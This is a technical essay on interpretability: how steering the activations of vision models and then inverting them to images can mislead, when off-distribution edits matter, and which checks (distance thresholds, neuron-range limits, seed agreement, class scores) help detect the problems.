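Steering can produce activations that no photograph would produce, which researchers call off-distribution. An inverter trained on photographs still produces an image from them, but its training doesn't determine what that image should show. These activations are hard to notice because the image often looks normal.

### Mixing two feature maps

When Neukirch and colleagues blended the feature maps of two photographs, the reconstructions usually matched the blend worst when the two were weighted equally. They conclude that averaging two feature maps is not generally well defined. Some mixtures still gave sensible pictures, such as a bird from one photograph in the landscape of another.

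A drop in similarity is a weak warning, though. Suppose the two vectors at some position have equal length and are perpendicular. A reconstruction that matched the first photograph perfectly and ignored the second would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the equal mixture, which is higher than the 0.61 that ordinary ConvNeXt reconstructions reach. To check whether both photographs contributed, a researcher would also have to compare the reconstruction with each one separately.

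For ResNet50, a stricter test is to count the negative entries in φ′, which takes almost no time. The last step before ResNet50's final feature map replaces negative numbers with zero, so no image can produce a map with a negative entry, but shrinking an MCD concept can. For example, if an entry of φ is 0 because the concept contributes +2 and the other parts contribute −2, subtracting 0.75 × 2 leaves −1.5. ConvNeXt needs a statistical check because its last feature map can contain negative numbers. Neukirch and colleagues call for a way to detect feature maps outside the model's scope, but their May 2025 manuscript doesn't provide one.

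### Harmless and harmful divergence

Off-distribution activations don't always matter. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied three common kinds of edit in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping learned coordinates between two inputs. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

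Combining coordinates from two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps can produce points outside any natural region except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

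The divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh.

Steering is harmful when it activates parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small example with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. They steer two class B inputs towards A by adding the difference of means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

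| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered inputs now count as A, but the first does so only because it activates unit 3, which none of the natural inputs activates. Setting its fourth number back to 0 puts the vector midway between the two natural A inputs, turns unit 3 off and lowers the score to 0. The steering succeeded, but we learn nothing from it about how the network normally recognises A.

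An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the steered input still counts as A in one context but switches to a third class, C, in another context where natural inputs would not switch. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss the switch.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Unit 3 is fine if someone only wants to control the output, but not if they want to know how the network works. Steered reconstructions add a complication because both the head and the inverter take φ′ as input. ResNet50's head only averages and takes weighted sums, so it has no silent units to activate. The inverter has many, so a divergence that is harmless for the class score may still activate them and distort the picture.

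Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a training loss that pulls edited activations towards natural ones with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between the natural and edited distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. But the loss applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and they had no general method for telling the two apart.

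### Telling the two apart

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested possible methods by creating cases with a known answer. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an edit pushed the activations out of their natural range. They could then switch the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

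The obvious method, measuring how far the edited activations lie from natural ones, was poor at picking out the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. Distances to the nearest natural activation, or to a flat surface through the nearest ones, had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.62. In many cases, the planted-pathway edits were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the classifier's decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

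Their own method reruns the model with the edit while limiting each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A large loss means that the edit relied on unusual activity. The method's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, as in the disc example. A version that also moves the activations closer to natural combinations did better in most of these cases.

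In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits relied on out-of-range neurons. But the same test detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways that work through unusual combinations, so it can't rule out similar pathways in the unmodified models.

How a researcher finds a direction also matters. When Liu and Chen trained an edit to produce the desired answer while pathways of the more visible kinds were present, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on a pronoun task went mainly through them. Optimisation favours whichever pathway most easily produces the desired output, which is a reason to be more careful with directions optimised for an output than with SAE features or differences of means, although the example with three units shows that a difference of means can fail too.

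For images, the method would be most interesting to apply to the inverter. A researcher could record the range of each inverter unit on activations from photographs, limit the units to those ranges while inverting φ′, and check whether the white tail still appears. So far, the evidence for the method comes only from language models.

### Could any image produce the steered activations?

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered language-model activations almost surely match no prompt. Their proof starts from the fact that a model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of these points almost surely doesn't produce another.

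A steering vector isn't random, so the proof needs another step. The squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere, even when the steering vector is a difference of means that comes from the model itself.

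They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models. They recovered the exact prompt from natural activations, but the search failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When they instead took the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt, which led to the model's unsteered answer. This resembles the image searches that returned the original photograph from heavily disturbed activations.

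The counting argument also applies to stored image files, since their pixels can take only finitely many values. But it shows very little there, because it would also rule out activations halfway between those of two images that differ by a single brightness level. If pixels can take any value in a range, the argument fails.

For transformers, part of the opposite is true. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a common type of transformer block can produce any output from some input. Such a block computes

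g(x) = F(LN(x)) + x,

where LN rescales x to a bounded size and F is the rest of the block. Because LN(x) is bounded, F(LN(x)) can't exceed some length M. To reach a target y, we need an x with x = y − F(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and a continuous map from a ball to itself always leaves some point where it is (Brouwer's fixed point theorem). That point is the required x. Chaining such blocks preserves the property.

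So for any steered tokens φ′ in such a network, some first-layer tokens would produce them. But there may be no image that produces those first-layer tokens, because the theorem allows any real numbers as input tokens, while a vision transformer computes its tokens from pixels. In DINOv3, each patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 colour values, which the first layer turns into a token of 1,024 numbers. Images can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible first-layer tokens. A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 colour values, but its patch tokens have 262,144 numbers, so a random change to all the tokens will almost surely match no image exactly, even if pixel values are continuous.

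ResNet50's last feature map, by contrast, has fewer numbers than the image, so its size doesn't rule out an image that matches the changed map. But no image can match a changed map with negative entries. FeatInv is limited further because MiniSD makes each picture from a latent of 4,096 numbers, while the feature map has 100,352. Near any given picture, FeatInv can therefore match changes along at most about 4 percent of the map's independent directions.

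For steering, an image whose activations were very close to φ′ would serve just as well as an exact match. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether such close matches exist for language models, and for images the answer will depend on the direction and strength of the edit.

### Checking the distance to natural activations

The best example of a distance check in a vision model comes from Nolting and colleagues, who steered their gorilla-recognition model along a direction for sex. For each reference photograph, they measured the distance from its final embedding φ_j to the nearest other one. The 99th percentile of these distances is the threshold τ. They count a steered embedding φ′ as degraded if

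min_j ‖φ′ − φ_j‖ > τ.

This threshold is set so that about 1 percent of the reference embeddings exceed it. At a steering strength of 16, 24 percent of the closest matches switched to the opposite sex, and fewer than 1 percent of the steered embeddings exceeded the threshold. At higher strengths, more matches switched, but nearly all the embeddings were degraded.

The check was more revealing for age. A probe could detect age almost as well as sex (AUROC 0.89 compared with 0.91), but steering substantially changed the matches only at strengths that had already degraded many embeddings. Without the check, someone might have taken these changes as evidence that the model uses age.

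To apply this to steered reconstructions, a researcher has to measure φ′ itself. Measuring f(D(φ′)), the activations of the decoded picture, would be almost useless, because a realistic picture tends to have realistic activations even if φ′ was impossible.

The check should also be run at the layer whose activations the inverter takes as input. Moving an activation by δ can increase its distance to the nearest natural one by at most ‖δ‖, so a short edit almost always passes. Gu and colleagues' dense-gradient and combined edits differ in length only after the encoder's last block, so a check before that block would hardly distinguish them.

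The reference set also has to exclude the photograph being edited, because otherwise φ′ always has φ as a close neighbour. Given Liu and Chen's results, passing the check is not evidence that the network or the inverter processed φ′ normally, since the check can catch only the more obvious failures.

If φ′ fails, the simplest response is to take a smaller step, but a step can be too small to have any effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares steering vectors with the change that a task naturally makes in a language model's activations. In its two settings, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and vectors only as long as the natural change had very little effect.

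The same study had more success with a model fine-tuned to write down a running state after each move. An edit built from natural differences between states made this model continue from the edited state 80 to 91 percent of the time. Small edits can therefore work if they change something the network uses at that point. When steering toward a white tail, it would help to report the steering strength relative to the average difference along v between white-tailed and dark-tailed birds. For example, if that difference is 4, an edit of 4 is plausible but one of 40 is not.

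### Realistic pictures of impossible activations

FeatInv builds on a generator that produces realistic pictures from any feature map, so a picture's realism is no evidence that it matches φ′. For example, Neukirch and colleagues consider the image quality of reconstructions from averaged feature maps acceptable, even though these reconstructions match the original activations poorly.

Steered activations may contain a contradiction that the inverter has to resolve. Suppose an edit strengthens "white tail" but leaves "black tail" unchanged. No bird has both, so the diffusion model might generate a white tail with one seed and a black tail with another, and each image would look fine by itself.

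This problem shows up as disagreement between seeds, and the remedy is to generate several samples. If the inverter produced a white tail half the time by chance, five seeds would all show one only about 3 percent of the time. The unedited activations need the same number of samples, since the tail may be white in those pictures too. Counting is important because almost any single picture is possible. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a common type of diffusion model can produce any image from some starting noise if it adds no noise during generation.

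Agreement between seeds isn't proof either, since an inverter with a strong bias may add the same grey back every time.

A more general test is to ask how much of the whole edit comes back after a round trip. Let δ = φ′ − φ be the edit and Δ = f(D(φ′)) − f(D(φ)) the change after re-encoding. The share that returns is

ρ = (Δ · δ) / ‖δ‖².

If ρ is 1, the full edit came back, and if it is 0, none of it did. The rest of the change, Δ − ρδ, was not part of the requested edit. Suppose δ has length 10, Δ has length 12, and ρ is 0.4. Then the part of Δ along the edit has length 4, and the unrequested part has length √(144 − 16) ≈ 11.3. Most of the difference between the two pictures would then reflect something other than the edit. This small extension of the round-trip test has not yet been tried on real reconstructions.

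Gu and colleagues propose the more ambitious remedy of training SAEs and decoders so that an edit is still present when the decoded image is passed back through the classifier. This could reduce invented detail, but rewarding a decoder for matching the edit could also encourage hidden signals in the image, like CycleGAN's.

### Correlated properties

Sometimes the unrequested change comes from the direction itself. Suppose 80 percent of the photographs with white tails show a grey back, compared with 30 percent of those without. If the two properties simply add up in the activations, the difference of means is

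v = v_tail + (0.8 − 0.3) v_grey = v_tail + 0.5 v_grey.

Steering along v then adds half a grey back along with the white tail, so the image would be misleading even if the inverter made no errors.

Nolting and colleagues describe how this can arise from the way people collect photographs. Nursing infants influenced their probe for female gorillas, and in their polar bear videos, two of the zoos had only females. A probe could score well on those videos by detecting the enclosure, so steering an image of a polar bear towards "female" might change the wall behind the bear. The probe's AUROC was 1.0 on a zoo that wasn't in its training data, but that test included only two bears.

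SAE features can have the same problem. Low-activation photographs don't fully solve it, because they may lack all of the correlated properties at once.

The visible sign is an extra change that recurs from one photograph to the next. But if a grey back appears whenever the tail turns white, the picture can't show whether the direction or the inverter added it. Three further tests can help:

- Measure "grey back" in φ and φ′ before any inversion, with a probe from well-matched photographs. If it rises, the direction contains it.
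- Remove the correlated part from the direction and steer again. If u is a direction of length 1 for "grey back", the new direction is v − (v · u)u. If the back still turns grey, the inverter is the more likely cause.
- Invert a real photograph of a bird with a white tail and a brown back, without steering. If the back comes out grey, the inverter tends to add grey by itself.

If the network represents white and grey with similar directions, removing u in the second test also removes part of "white tail", so the researcher should check that the edit still moves the tail feature. Balancing the photographs is better where possible, because the second term in the formula for v would disappear if both sets had grey backs equally often.

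### What the activations contain and what the head uses

A steered reconstruction can be accurate and still reveal little about the classifier's decision, because the inverter reconstructs an image from all the information it can recover from the activations, while the classifier's head may use only part of that information.

Nolting and colleagues, for example, compared DINOv3 before and after its training on gorillas. A probe could separate the sexes about equally well in both versions, so the model already encoded sex before it had learned to recognise any individual gorilla. An inverter for the original DINOv3 might show the difference between the sexes clearly, whether or not a later system used it. Training also changed the probe's direction. The cosine similarity between the two versions' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last, so a direction from the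 original encoder may be a poor guide to the fine-tuned one.

Gu and colleagues likewise note that edits to patch features are often not directly connected to predictions. Editing a patch feature can add green herbs to a picture without changing the prediction of a classifier on top of the encoder.

An image can also fail to show an edit that strongly affects the classifier. Suppose each of the 49 vectors in ResNet50's last feature map has length 40, and the weight vector for "indigo bunting" has length 1.5. Adding a vector of length 2 in the direction of those weights at every position is an edit of only 5 percent, but it raises the class score by 1.5 × 2 = 3. This multiplies the odds of "indigo bunting" against a class whose score stays the same by about 20. FeatInv's ResNet50 reconstructions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.40 to the original features. If the original and reconstructed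 vectors have equal lengths, the ordinary reconstruction error is roughly 22 times as large as the edit, so the pictures might not show the edit at all.

The remedy is to print the class scores g(φ) and g(φ′) beside the two images. These should include the scores of the closest rival classes, because a classifier's decision depends on the differences between scores. If every score falls by 3, for example, the probabilities do not change.

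If only the picture changes, the concept is present in the activations but this head doesn't seem to use it for this photograph. In Grant and colleagues' example, an edit that made no difference in one context changed the answer in another, so the scores should come from several photographs with different backgrounds and poses. If only the scores change, a larger edit or a more accurate inverter may be necessary.

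### Which remedies researchers have tried

Most of these remedies come from work that doesn't produce steered images.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence from steered reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Off-distribution activations | Gu and colleagues compared several strengths and found that weaker edits can avoid ruined pictures |
| Several seeds | Details that the inverter invents | Neukirch and colleagues use five pairs per map, but don't measure how many errors this prevents |
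| A second inverter | Details that one inverter invents | Todorov and colleagues tried this on faces, with four concepts |
| Distance to natural activations | Off-distribution activations | None; Nolting and colleagues tested it on embeddings without making images |
| Limiting later neurons to natural ranges | Harmful divergence | None; Liu and Chen tested it on language models |
| Removing a correlated direction | Entangled concepts | None in the FeatInv or RecSAEI experiments |
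| Class scores beside the images | Concepts that the head doesn't use | None for FeatInv's steered maps; Gu and colleagues' encoders have no class head |

The distance check and the class scores would be the easiest to add, since neither needs a new model. For FeatInv, a researcher could compute both from the feature maps before generating any pictures. A useful first experiment would be to steer the same concept at increasing strengths, record the distance and the scores at each step, and ask people at which strength the pictures stop making sense. If the distance rose before the pictures stopped making sense, it could be the detector that Neukirch and colleagues ask for.
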